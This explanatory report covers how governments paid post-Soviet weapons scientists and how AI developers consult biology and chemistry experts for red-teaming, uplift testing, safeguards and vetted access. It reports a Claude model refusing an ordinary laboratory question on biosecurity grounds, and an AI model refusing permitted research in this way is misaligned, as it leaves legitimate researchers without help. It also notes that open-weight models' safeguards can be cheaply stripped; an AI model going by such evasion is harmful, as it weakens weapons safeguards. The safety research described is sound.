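# Engaging Biology, Chemistry and Other Weapons Experts to Reduce AI Misuse

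## What does engaging weapons experts mean, and how could it reduce AI misuse?

Engaging weapons experts means bringing people who understand biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons into work that makes such weapons harder for others to obtain. Governments did this on a large scale in the 1990s. The Soviet collapse had left many weapons scientists short of money, so the United States and its partners paid for civilian research to keep them from selling their expertise to others. In the 2020s, AI developers began to hire and consult experts because large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer technical questions for almost anyone, and some answers could help someone build a weapon.

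The word "expert" covers two groups here. A former weapons scientist worked in a state programme that developed, produced or tested such weapons. A domain expert, such as a hospital microbiologist, has training in a relevant science, whether or not they have worked on weapons. The post-Soviet programmes aimed to pay weapons scientists, while AI developers seem to draw mostly on domain experts. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism, academic researchers, and trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology. Most of the developers' advisers have probably never worked on weapons, but this is an inference, because no developer appears to publish a count of those who have.

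### The basic terms

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin deliberately released to cause disease, death or incapacitation, and a chemical weapon as toxic chemicals used to cause harm or death. A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. All four are related to large civilian fields: the chemical industry, vaccine research, radiotherapy and nuclear power.

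Much of the knowledge needed to make weapons is dual-use, meaning that it also serves legitimate work. Reactor physics, for example, is used to generate electricity but also matters to a bomb programme. Chivers (2026) reports in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* that, according to a Google DeepMind researcher, information that helps an AI system make a vaccine can also be used for a weapon. A developer therefore cannot delete such knowledge from its model without also deleting knowledge that is useful in medicine.

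Explicit knowledge is knowledge a person can write down, such as a bread recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes with practice and is hard to write down, such as telling from the feel of the dough that it needs more time. A beginner without that skill can follow a perfect recipe and still make bad bread. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of beginners who worked on biology problems at a computer, lists specialised expertise and tacit knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

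Developers try to measure how much of that barrier remains. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on multiple-choice questions that the company wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Some answers were obscure to anyone outside the field, and others were known only to people who had tried the procedure. Every model compared beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. A year later the gap had narrowed. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 model scored 78.3% on a test of biological-risk knowledge that OpenAI also built with Gryphon, and 85.0% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to estimate what safety training might hide.

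Being able to pick the right answer to a question about a failed experiment does not mean being able to notice the failure in the lab. The boundary between these two kinds of knowledge can also shift. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study of knowledge management, not weapons, describes models that infer patterns from experts' decisions and turn them into written steps for novices. Wrong advice, as well as a lack of skill, can hold beginners back. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the research organisations SecureBio and RAND studied transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that models often gave wrong advice.

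Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. In AI, it usually means trying to get a model to give harmful help. Google's technical report on its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) models describes an outside team of specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics, who played malicious actors with a defined mission and had to build a plan within fixed limits of time and resources. The team found that the model gave detailed and often accurate information in some scenarios. Logistics expertise is useful in such tests because a plan can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with science.

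Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Suppose 30 out of 100 beginners can repair a bicycle gearbox using web searches, and 45 out of another 100 can do it using web searches and a chatbot. The uplift is 15 percentage points. The comparison matters because a model can give an impressive answer that a search engine would have supplied anyway. Researchers can rarely test real weapons tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite national security law, the weapons treaties and information hazards, which are the risks of spreading true information. Researchers often test harmless substitutes instead, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue that the results also apply to weapons.

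A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse some requests, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that identify harmful requests or answers and can block them. Developers have said they will strengthen safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training to create a biological or chemical threat.

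### Paying experts so that they do not sell their skill

The oldest argument for engagement is that paid civilian work gives scientists with rare skills who have lost their income a reason to refuse offers from governments or groups that want a weapon. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Scientist Engagement & Redirection* presents the agency's workshops, training and commercial partnerships as a way to lower the risk that someone recruits weapons scientists for military purposes. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) describes the alternative as scientists continuing to design weapons or selling their expertise abroad.

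Such a payment can reduce harm only if there is a buyer and the programme reaches a scientist whom the buyer wants and who would otherwise accept. The civilian work must be good enough that the scientist refuses the buyer, and it must last, because the scientist will still have the skill when a grant runs out. The buyer must also fail to find someone else.

There is some evidence that weapons expertise has buyers. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that two American journalists found Iranian officials' business cards at several former Soviet bioweapons institutes. The directors acknowledged the visits but denied any interest in weapons work.

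Reaching the right scientist looks like the link most likely to fail. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) asks how a programme can tell who is a weapons scientist at all, and then which of them would be willing to sell. A survey figure gives a feel for the problem. State Department's *Nonproliferation of WMD Expertise* cites a 2003 poll in which 20% of Russian scientists with weapons expertise said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq for a year or more. That is a worrying share, but it also means that a programme which paid scientists at random would spend about four-fifths of its money on people who said they would not consider going. (Some may have been less than frank, and considering a job in Iran is not the same as agreeing to build a weapon there.)

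The other weakness is duration. Scientist engagement involves weapons scientists in civilian projects, often through short research grants, while redirection moves them into lasting civilian jobs, which is harder. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* argues that US programmes drifted from redirection towards engagement, partly because engagement was easier to count. As a result, it argues, they came to fund younger scientists who expected to keep their weapons jobs anyway and were not the main worry.

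### Consulting experts to find and block dangerous help

When an AI developer consults a virologist, the danger comes from a product that millions of people use, not from the chance that the virologist might sell their expertise. The virologist's knowledge helps the developer inspect that product. A grant influences one scientist, but a correction to a model applies to every user at once, as does a mistake. The developer also has to repeat the work for each new model.

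Engaging weapons experts can reduce AI misuse only if an expert recognises that an answer is dangerous, the developer acts on the warning, the resulting safeguard holds against people who try to get past it, and a would-be attacker has no easy substitute for the AI's help.

Experts are hardest to replace in recognizing dangerous capabilities. Herzog, Berke and colleagues argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability but need weapons and conflict experts to judge when it creates a concrete security risk. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, puts it more bluntly in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026): "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." But subject knowledge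 alone is not enough. OpenAI notes that most professional red teamers cannot judge whether a biological answer is harmful, while most biologists have little experience breaking models, and it pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests.

Experts also disagree about which answers are dangerous. Esvelt was alarmed by some conversations with AI models and gave them to the newspaper, but Google's biologists reviewed the ones with Gemini and concluded that the information was public and not harmful. When experts don't agree on what an answer would let someone do, a developer can find one to support either view.

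The developer then has to act, sometimes before anyone has proved a danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it activated stronger protections against help with CBRN weapons as a precaution, because the model's results on its tests had improved. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by a company to test a chatbot before release, told The New York Times that the company added some safeguards after his findings, but he thought them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement stops him from naming the product, so outsiders cannot check whether he was right. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) calls on developers to assess capabilities before release and supports stronger oversight as risks rise. However, these are principles from a conference, and an adviser who warns a company has no power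 to make it act.

The safeguards developers add may not prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues judge that safeguards have improved but remain imperfect, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that they did not meaningfully impede the beginners in its study.

The availability of substitutes is probably the biggest limit on this approach, because neither the expert nor the developer controls it. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tests in which open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, were nearly as capable as the leading commercial ones. Researchers in those tests could also remove the models' safeguards at little cost. If an attacker can download a model that gives a comparable answer, one company's refusal delays them by only a few hours.

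Every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. If the attacker can find a good substitute 80% of the time, the last factor falls to 0.2 and the result to about 0.10. Better advice would then help little, since even an expert who never missed a danger would raise the result only to about 0.13.

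That arithmetic is too harsh in one respect, because an attacker who has to switch models may lose time or get worse advice. Information is also only part of what an attack requires. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, calls it "one small step" on a long pathway that still involves obtaining materials, laboratory work and release. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, agrees that physical bottlenecks matter but thinks they are weakening. Since an attacker who gets the information could still fail at a later step, it would be wrong to count every safeguard failure as a weapon or every success as a prevented attack.

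### Vetting experts as users

Experts are also customers of AI developers. A safeguard that blocks weapons questions will block some legitimate ones, and if this hinders science too much, the developer comes under pressure to loosen the limits for everyone. Developers can relieve this pressure through trusted access, which means giving vetted users abilities they withhold from the public. This reduces harm indirectly, by making strict public limits easier to tolerate.

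Refusals do hinder legitimate researchers, though there is little evidence of how much. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes putting one ordinary laboratory question to two Claude models and four open-weight ones. The newer Claude refused on biosecurity grounds, and all the others answered. A molecular biologist gave the two best open-weight answers 85% and the older Claude's 75%. The test used only one question, written by the same biologist who graded the answers. Still, in this case the refusal inconvenienced a legitimate researcher and would have done little to stop anyone else, since the other models answered.

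OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 is an example of this arrangement. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra, the company's general model, but different limits on what it will answer and who may use it. Infobae reports that it refused 9.4% of questions on the biological-risk test, compared with 29.2% for Astra. Organisations that want to use it must show that they have a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for the model and control over who gets access.

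This approach requires a public limit strict enough to matter, a check that admits honest users and keeps out dangerous ones, and an organisation that does not let the access leak. The check is the most likely to fail, because credentials are good evidence of a person's skills but weak evidence of their intentions. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarises five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. In such cases, a degree or a university address would not have been enough to establish that a user was safe to admit, and skilled users may gain the most from a capable model. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, told The New York Times that his concern was AI in experienced hands, and that he doubted a do-it-yourself amateur could build a virus.

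Vetting therefore faces the same problem as the programmes for Soviet scientists, which is how to tell which skilled people would misuse their skills. A wrong guess does more harm in vetting, because it gives a more permissive model to someone the scheme was meant to keep out, while a grant programme that guesses wrong only wastes money on someone harmless.

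## How were former weapons scientists engaged after the Cold War?

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes for developing and producing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. After the country collapsed in 1991, many of the institutes' scientists took large pay cuts or lost their jobs. By early 1992, Western governments feared that terrorists or countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea would buy these scientists' skills.

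Nobody knew exactly how many weapons scientists there were. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites science centre officials' estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, not counting thousands of junior scientists and technicians. Directors of some institutes told the auditors that about half their staff had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, but these were mostly junior or support staff. Senior scientists, who worried Western governments most, had more often stayed.

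Some of those who left went to the West. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes a physics institute in Kharkiv, Ukraine, whose staff fell from about 6,500 before 1991 to 2,500. Officials there said that many young specialists had gone to countries such as Germany, Israel, Canada and Brazil, and that they knew of nobody who had gone to a country of concern. (They might not have known, or might not have wanted to say.)

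The United States engaged former weapons scientists through five programmes in three departments. The State Department managed US participation in two international science centres, the Energy Department ran two programmes, and the Defense Department ran two efforts to convert weapons factories, which the Arms Control Association counts as separate programmes. All five were supposed to create civilian jobs, but the science centres mainly paid for research.

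### The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) in Kyiv. The centres began funding projects in 1994 and 1995. By March 2001, project funding had reached $328.5 million, including about $159 million from the US government and $105 million from the European Union.

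According to GAO, a senior weapons scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The centres paid this money into the scientists' personal bank accounts and paid the institutes separately for overheads such as heating, up to 10% of a project's cost. This gave institute directors less opportunity to divert the scientists' pay.

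Most of the work was part-time. Of the roughly 6,500 senior scientists who worked on US-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters did so for 100 days or less. Still, 50 days on a grant paid about as much as an average Russian worker earned in 250 days. Scientists could keep working for their institutes the rest of the year, and the project agreements did not stop those in Russia from doing nuclear weapons research.

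A project began with a proposal, which the scientists sent through their institute to their own government. The government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior scientists named in it had weapons expertise. The centre then sent it to the funders. In Washington, the State Department led an interagency review with the Departments of Defense and Energy, which covered three things:

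- **Policy.** Reviewers looked for conflicts with US policy, such as an institute that was also working with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field.
- **Science.** Scientists from the US national laboratories and elsewhere judged the quality of the work. The reviewers recommended rejecting a project if senior weapons scientists made up less than half the team.
- **Proliferation.** Officials looked for military uses. They rejected a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads.

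The departments then agreed on a list, and the centre's funders made the final decision jointly. A scientifically fairly weak proposal could still win money if it came from an institute that particularly worried the United States. Money was short. Before the Moscow centre's board meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31.

Centre staff visited each project at least once while it was running to interview scientists in confidence and compare their timesheets with the accounts. The most serious violation the Kyiv centre reported to GAO was by a scientist who charged for time he spent in hospital and then paid the money back. Staff had to give 20 to 35 days' notice before visiting, and they had no right to check what a scientist did outside the project.

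### Programmes meant to create jobs

The Energy Department launched Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) in 1994. It was meant to supplement scientists' salaries at first and create private-sector jobs for them later. Early projects paired US national laboratories with weapons institutes, without a company, because this was the quickest way to reach the scientists. The department started 447 of these projects and later 479 that included a US company. By October 2007 the programme had 929 projects, including drafts, at about 200 institutes. Over 80% of the projects focused on Russia.

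In 1998 the department added the Nuclear Cities Initiative for the ten closed cities at the heart of Russia's nuclear weapons complex. The programme tried to create civilian jobs in the cities and help Russia shrink the complex, rather than pay scientists directly. Its early projects included community development and low-tech work open to any resident. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) warned that the initiative might cost $600 million over five years. By December 2000, the department had committed only about $16 million.

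The Defense Department looked for American companies to help convert Russian military factories. The Arms Control Association says it usually chose the lowest bidder, which often had no experience of Russia or of converting a weapons plant. The Russians had expected high-tech projects that used their skills, but many of the American companies made low-tech consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos to make baby diapers. Most of the Russian institutes interested in conversion made conventional weapons, so even a successful project might not have involved the people the programme was meant for.

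### One project through the Energy Department's programme

One IPP project had a budget of about $1.3 million to make a low-cost artificial leg for developing countries. Under the programme's rules, as GAO described them in 2007, such a project went through the following steps.

A US national laboratory wrote the project proposal, sometimes at the suggestion of a foreign institute or an American company. The laboratory's project manager listed the participants and put each in one of three categories: direct experience with weapons of mass destruction, experience with the underlying technologies, or no relevant experience. At least 60% of the participants were supposed to have had relevant experience before 1991.

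The department would approve the project only if it also had an American company as its industry partner. The company had to join the United States Industry Coalition and match the department's money in cash or in kind, for example with equipment or staff time. The coalition judged whether the product could sell and asked for the outline of a business plan. The main difference from the science centres was that commercial potential counted for more.

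The proposal then went to a board of representatives from the participating laboratories, and on to the Energy Department, which consulted the State and Defense Departments before making the final decision. Energy Department officials counted at least eight and sometimes ten stages at which someone was supposed to check the participants' weapons experience. Some of these came after approval, including a check by the organisation that made the payments and a review before each further year's funding.

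At least 65% of each project's money had to go abroad, which for the artificial leg meant about $845,000. The rule followed a 1999 GAO report, which found that only 37% of the first $63.5 million had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union and that most of the rest had gone to the US national laboratories. Congress then capped the laboratories' share of the programme's funds at 35%, and the department applied this limit to each project. Its payment procedures were slightly stricter, with at least 70% going abroad. Scientists did not necessarily receive 65%, because supplies, equipment and institute overheads also counted as money spent abroad.

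To be paid, participants had to declare whether they had weapons experience and choose a code for it. The US Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF), one of three organisations that handled payments, used a letter for the field and a number for the type of expertise. "D1", for example, meant basic knowledge of nuclear weapons, including their design. CRDF had nine nuclear codes, four chemical and four biological. The Moscow centre had a similar list, but the Kyiv centre had only one code for all chemical weapons expertise and one for all biological, so a biologist's form there gave much less information about what that person could do.

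The institute's director certified the declaration, followed by the ministry responsible for the institute. American officials had few ways to check it. The Russian government refused to provide scientists' CVs, and three officials from US national laboratories said Russian law prohibited them from asking participants about their backgrounds. The team could also change after the review. For a Ukrainian project on straw-fired boilers, the department reviewed the backgrounds of 18 people, but only five of them were among the 24 who received payments.

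IPP money reached the scientists through CRDF or one of the two science centres. The department used these tax-exempt organisations to avoid foreign taxes because IPP had no intergovernmental agreement. The science centres paid participants every quarter, after receiving invoices, a technical report and evidence that the institute had sent the promised work to the American laboratory. If that work was faulty, it was usually too late to stop the quarter's payment. With CRDF, the department approved each invoice before releasing the money.

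These checks delayed payment. Scientists at nine of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed had waited between three months and a year for their money, a serious fault in a programme meant to keep people from being tempted by other offers. The artificial leg project lost nearly a year because Russian customs rejected a testing device that the Americans had labelled improperly.

### Biological and chemical institutes

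Most of IPP's projects in Russia involved nuclear specialists. The US Departments of Agriculture, Defense, Health and Human Services, and State also ran separate efforts for biological institutes. The Arms Control Association found that, except for some staff who worked with former biological weapons experts, the job-creation programmes never drew up a joint list of weapons experts or institutes to help them set priorities.

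Congress prohibited IPP from paying anyone who was still working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them. As GAO describes it, this ban did not cover nuclear weapons scientists, so they could receive grants while continuing their weapons work. This was probably because treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright but recognise Russia as a nuclear-weapon state.

Biological proposals were also harder to judge because, as GAO notes, offensive and defensive research in biology are often difficult to tell apart. Reviewers therefore had to examine these projects with particular care. Two years earlier, GAO had warned that US officials might not be reviewing IPP's chemical and biological projects adequately before approving them.

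The biggest gap was access to four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence, which never submitted a proposal to the Moscow centre. Every proposal needed the Russian government's approval, so the State Department had no way to reach the scientists there through the centre. These institutes may have mattered most, because Russia's plans for its inherited biological weapons capability were still unclear. American auditors visited two other biological institutes, in Obolensk and Lyubuchany, but learned little there about the four military ones.

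Even at institutes open to visitors, it was hard to tell who had worked on weapons. An official at a US laboratory was confident that his $250,000 project on microorganisms supported former biological weapons scientists. When GAO visited the Russian institute in July 2007, the project leader said that neither he nor the institute had ever done such work, and the Energy Department cancelled the project that month. Officials could also overlook former weapons scientists. Another microbiology institute near Moscow had never been part of the weapons programme, but some of its scientists had come from institutes that had.

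### Iraq and Libya

In 2004, at the State Department's request, the Energy Department began using IPP to help weapons scientists in Iraq and Libya. It briefed Congress but did not get explicit permission to work outside the former Soviet Union. A senior official told GAO that the department expanded the programme to keep it relevant.

In Iraq, the department had spent about $2.7 million by May 2007 and approved 29 projects on subjects such as radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat. The projects were short because of the security situation, and staff at the laboratory that managed most of them said few had commercial potential. The programme originally required a business plan, but in Iraq it mostly gave scientists temporary work.

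The department took a different approach in Libya, where American officials estimated that about 200 scientists had weapons knowledge that posed a risk. The Libyan government said it would continue to pay their salaries, so the department concentrated on converting facilities, and helped scientists at the former nuclear research centre in Tajura move into seawater desalination. Of the $934,000 it had spent by May 2007, about $910,000 went to US national laboratories and only $24,000, or 3%, was spent in Libya, compared with the 65% required elsewhere. GAO objected that the department had put no limit on the laboratories' share of the Libya funding.

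### What became of the programmes

The Defense Department's two efforts ended first, one in the mid-1990s and the other later, after large budget cuts. The Energy Department merged the Nuclear Cities Initiative with IPP in 2002, but this did little to make them work together. The Nuclear Cities Initiative closed in September 2006, when the US–Russian agreement behind it expired.

By 2007 the Russian economy had recovered, and a senior Russian atomic energy official told GAO that IPP was no longer relevant. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes from its science centre programme, ending support for those that could pay salaries regularly and attract other funding. It graduated the Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research centre in Moscow, in fiscal year 2003, but the Energy Department then funded six new projects at Kurchatov and a related company. IPP-style work continued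 until at least January 2009, when NNSA, the Energy Department agency in charge of it, was still describing partnerships between American companies and former weapons personnel from Iraq, Libya and the former Soviet Union.

Both science centres still exist, but the ISTC is no longer in Moscow. The Astana Times' *ISTC Opens Headquarters in Kazakhstan* reports that Kazakhstan became its host country and that the headquarters would be at Nazarbayev University. A list of members published by Tbilisi State University includes the United States but not Russia, one of the centre's founders. The list uses the name Nur-Sultan for the Kazakh capital, which was its name from 2019 to 2022, so Russia had left by 2022.

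The centre now does much more than support former Soviet weapons scientists. In *Kazakhstan*, the centre's executive director, Angelieva (2025), lists technology transfer and science diplomacy among its purposes, and says it has supported 85,000 scientists through more than 4,700 projects worth about $1.5 billion. A Kazakh government page, *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025), gives lower totals of over 76,000 scientists and more than 4,500 projects. Both scientist totals exceed the highest estimate of the number of senior Soviet weapons scientists, so many of the scientists it has supported must come from outside the group the centre was founded to help. According to ISTC, its governing board met on 18 December 2025 to discuss plans for 2026.

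The Kyiv centre's future is less certain. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) reports that the centre has put more than $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects since it was founded. In 2022 Russia accused it of distributing grants for Pentagon biological weapons research, which the centre and Western governments denied. It was still active in September 2025, when it ran training in Azerbaijan on emergency medicine for CBRN incidents. Its board approved $16.2 million in funding for 2025.

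On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Kyiv centre and 65 other organisations. His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to withdraw "as soon as possible" but does not list the centre in Kazakhstan. The European Union still funds the Kyiv centre, but the United States was one of its two main donors and had provided about 72% of its project money up to 2000. The withdrawal also ends American participation in the centre's work to find opportunities for Ukrainian scientists displaced by the war.

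## Did those programmes keep weapons expertise from spreading?

The programmes probably made some scientists less willing to work for governments that wanted weapons, but nobody has shown how many leaks of expertise they prevented, if any. The best evidence in their favour is a survey comparing Russian scientists who received Western grants with those who did not. The programmes' own figures, mostly counts of scientists paid and jobs created, are much weaker.

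### The survey of 602 scientists

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists in 2002 and 2003. One-fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state (Ball and Gerber, 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*). The survey is almost certainly the source of the 20% figure that the State Department cites.

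According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of Ball's December 2004 lecture, the surveyed scientists worked at 20 institutes across Russia. None belonged to the Ministry of Atomic Energy, which refused to let the researchers in, so the survey missed the core of the nuclear weapons complex. The scientists worked in fields that could relate to weapons, but only some had done weapons research, so the article's abstract goes too far in calling them "Russian WMD scientists".

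Half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12% had applied for one without success, and 38% had never applied. The main question was whether they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Other questions covered how responsible they felt for how people used their research, whether they supported limits on weapons researchers working abroad (most did), and how they had adapted to living on grants.

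Of the scientists with Western grants, 12% would consider working in one of the four countries, compared with 25% of those without. If the 602 scientists were a simple random sample, the margin of error would put the true difference between about 7 and 19 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The real margin is wider because scientists at the same institute tend to resemble one another and there were only 20 institutes. Two equal groups at 12% and 25% would average 18.5%, but Ball gave the overall share as 21%. Missing answers or weighting might explain the discrepancy.

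The conference paper also titled *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* adds that grants from Russian sources made no such difference. It concludes that Western assistance works and that the United States should keep paying for it.

### Did the grants cause the difference?

Scientists chose whether to apply for the grants, and funders chose among the applicants, so the grants were not assigned at random. A physicist who had colleagues in Germany and wrote good English was probably more likely to win a Western grant, and also had better places to work than Iran. Such a person might have said no to the survey question even without a grant.

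Winners of Russian grants were no less willing to work in Syria, so the result for Western grants can't be explained simply by able scientists winning grants and not wanting to work there. But Western grants may also select for foreign contacts and sympathy with the West, which Russian grants would not, so self-selection could still explain the result.

The unsuccessful applicants would have made a better comparison group, since they too had wanted Western money, but the 25% figure combines them with the scientists who never applied. There were also only about 70 unsuccessful applicants, too few for a precise estimate.

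The answers themselves may also be biased. The State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own grants, and Ball's laboratory took part in the Energy Department's programme. Respondents who knew about the funding might have given the answer they thought their sponsor wanted. They could also have exaggerated the danger, since it was the reason for the grants. The result may still be right, but a survey by people with no stake in the programmes would be more convincing.

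A different grant programme better tests whether money changes what scientists do. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500 each, about a year's salary, to Soviet basic scientists who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists just above the cutoff with those just below it, who were probably very similar apart from the grant. The money more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and kept people in science, particularly outside Moscow.

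The effect on emigration was mixed. The individual grants seem to have reduced it only in Moscow. A second grant of $1,000, which the best-published scientists shared with their teams, seems to have made emigration easier, probably because it kept them productive enough to find work abroad. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), confirms the effects on publications and on staying in science, and finds that these effects lasted.

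Ganguli studied basic researchers, and many of their colleagues left for the United States, Israel or Europe, so these results cannot show whether grants stopped anyone from going to Iran. But they make it more plausible that the grants caused part of the difference Ball and Gerber found. They also show that a grant can make its recipient more employable elsewhere, which could work against the programme's aim of keeping people at home.

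### Considering a job and spreading expertise

Even if the grants caused the whole 13-point difference, the survey measured only what scientists said they would consider. For every 1,000 scientists who received a grant, 130 fewer would have been open to such a job. The grants kept 13 people at home if one in ten of those 130 would have gone, but only one or two if one in a hundred would have. The survey data don't show which is closer, or how many would have worked on weapons once they arrived.

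The survey question also left out ways of spreading expertise that don't require a scientist to move. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) describes foreign governments enlisting scientists in projects inside Russia, and says some scientists could be advising foreign programmes by email or selling documents. Schweitzer thought leaks were most likely on short, officially approved trips abroad. A scientist could do any of these things while receiving a Western grant. GAO noted in 2001 that some senior scientists worked on American-funded projects for as little as a few days a year, and that the State Department knew little about what they did the rest of the time.

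### Known cases of spread

The public evidence from the 1990s consists mostly of press reports and one memoir. The best-known report appeared in The New York Times in December 1998. According to Tucker's summary, Iran had offered former biological weapons scientists up to $5,000 a month, far more than most could earn in a year in Russia. Most refused, but scientists who spoke to the newspaper knew of at least five colleagues who had recently taken jobs in Iran. Two said that Iranian visitors had asked them outright to help develop biological weapons.

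Schweitzer's account of Iranian recruiting, including its report that half a dozen scientists had travelled to Iran, appears to rest on the same article. A Jamestown Foundation summary, which adds North Korea, Syria and China to the countries making offers, appears to rest on it too. All three are accounts of one investigation and shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

Other claims are harder to judge. In January 1999 an Iranian opposition group said that an Iranian general had signed up several Russian scientists, some on one-year contracts. The group had an interest in making the government look dangerous. The same month, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported that the director of a Russian plant disease institute had led a delegation to Tehran and passed on information that might be useful for attacking crops. If the report is true, the leak came from the head of an institute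 on an organised visit, and a grant to his staff would probably not have stopped it.

Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. He reportedly got no reply. His case suggests that some weapons scientists were willing to sell their skills, but that willingness alone did not lead to a sale.

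Nobody had a full count of where the scientists went. A Pentagon adviser told Tucker that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but no one knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Schweitzer cites 4,084 Russian researchers working abroad on temporary assignments in 1996 and guesses that several hundred were in such countries. Most of them may have had nothing to do with weapons. Tucker and Schweitzer wrote in 1999 and 2000, so their accounts leave out anything that came to light later.

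### Why few known leaks is weak evidence of success

The mass departure that newspapers predicted in 1992 did not happen, and Schweitzer writes that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets by 2000. We cannot tell whether the programmes were responsible, because nobody observed the counterfactual, which is how many scientists would have sold their skills without the programmes.

Most scientists would probably have stayed even without the programmes. Tucker says few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an unfamiliar culture, even for more money. Schweitzer cites the scientists' loyalty to Russia and to their institutes. He also describes Moscow physicists who were ready to repair video recorders to survive and said they had turned down approaches from the Middle East.

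The science centres did not begin funding projects until 1994, so their grants cannot explain why scientists stayed during the first two years after the Soviet collapse. Schweitzer's explanation for those years is that nearly everyone expected the crisis to be short. By 1999 that hope had gone, and the grants may have mattered more.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of no mass departure was 90% with the programmes and 80% without them. The absence of a mass departure would then be only weak evidence that the programmes helped, because it would be only nine-eighths as likely with them as without them. It would be strong evidence only if a mass departure had been likely without the programmes.

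Leaks may also have gone unnoticed. A scientist could email a design without leaving their job, and both the seller and the buyer would want to keep the sale secret. The four military biological institutes that the Moscow centre never reached could have offered a rough comparison, but American officials knew too little about them to say whether more expertise had leaked from them.

The State Department could have gathered better evidence by tracking both the scientists whose proposals it funded and those whose proposals it judged acceptable but did not fund. In March 2001, for example, it funded only about a third of the acceptable proposals. Comparing proposals that narrowly won or lost funding would have reduced the problem of self-selection. Such a study could have measured whether scientists stayed in civilian work or took foreign contracts, but it probably could not have measured leaks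 directly. If one scientist in 1,000 leaks expertise and a grant halves that risk, a study with 1,000 people in each group would average one leak in the unfunded group and half a leak in the funded group, a difference too small to detect.

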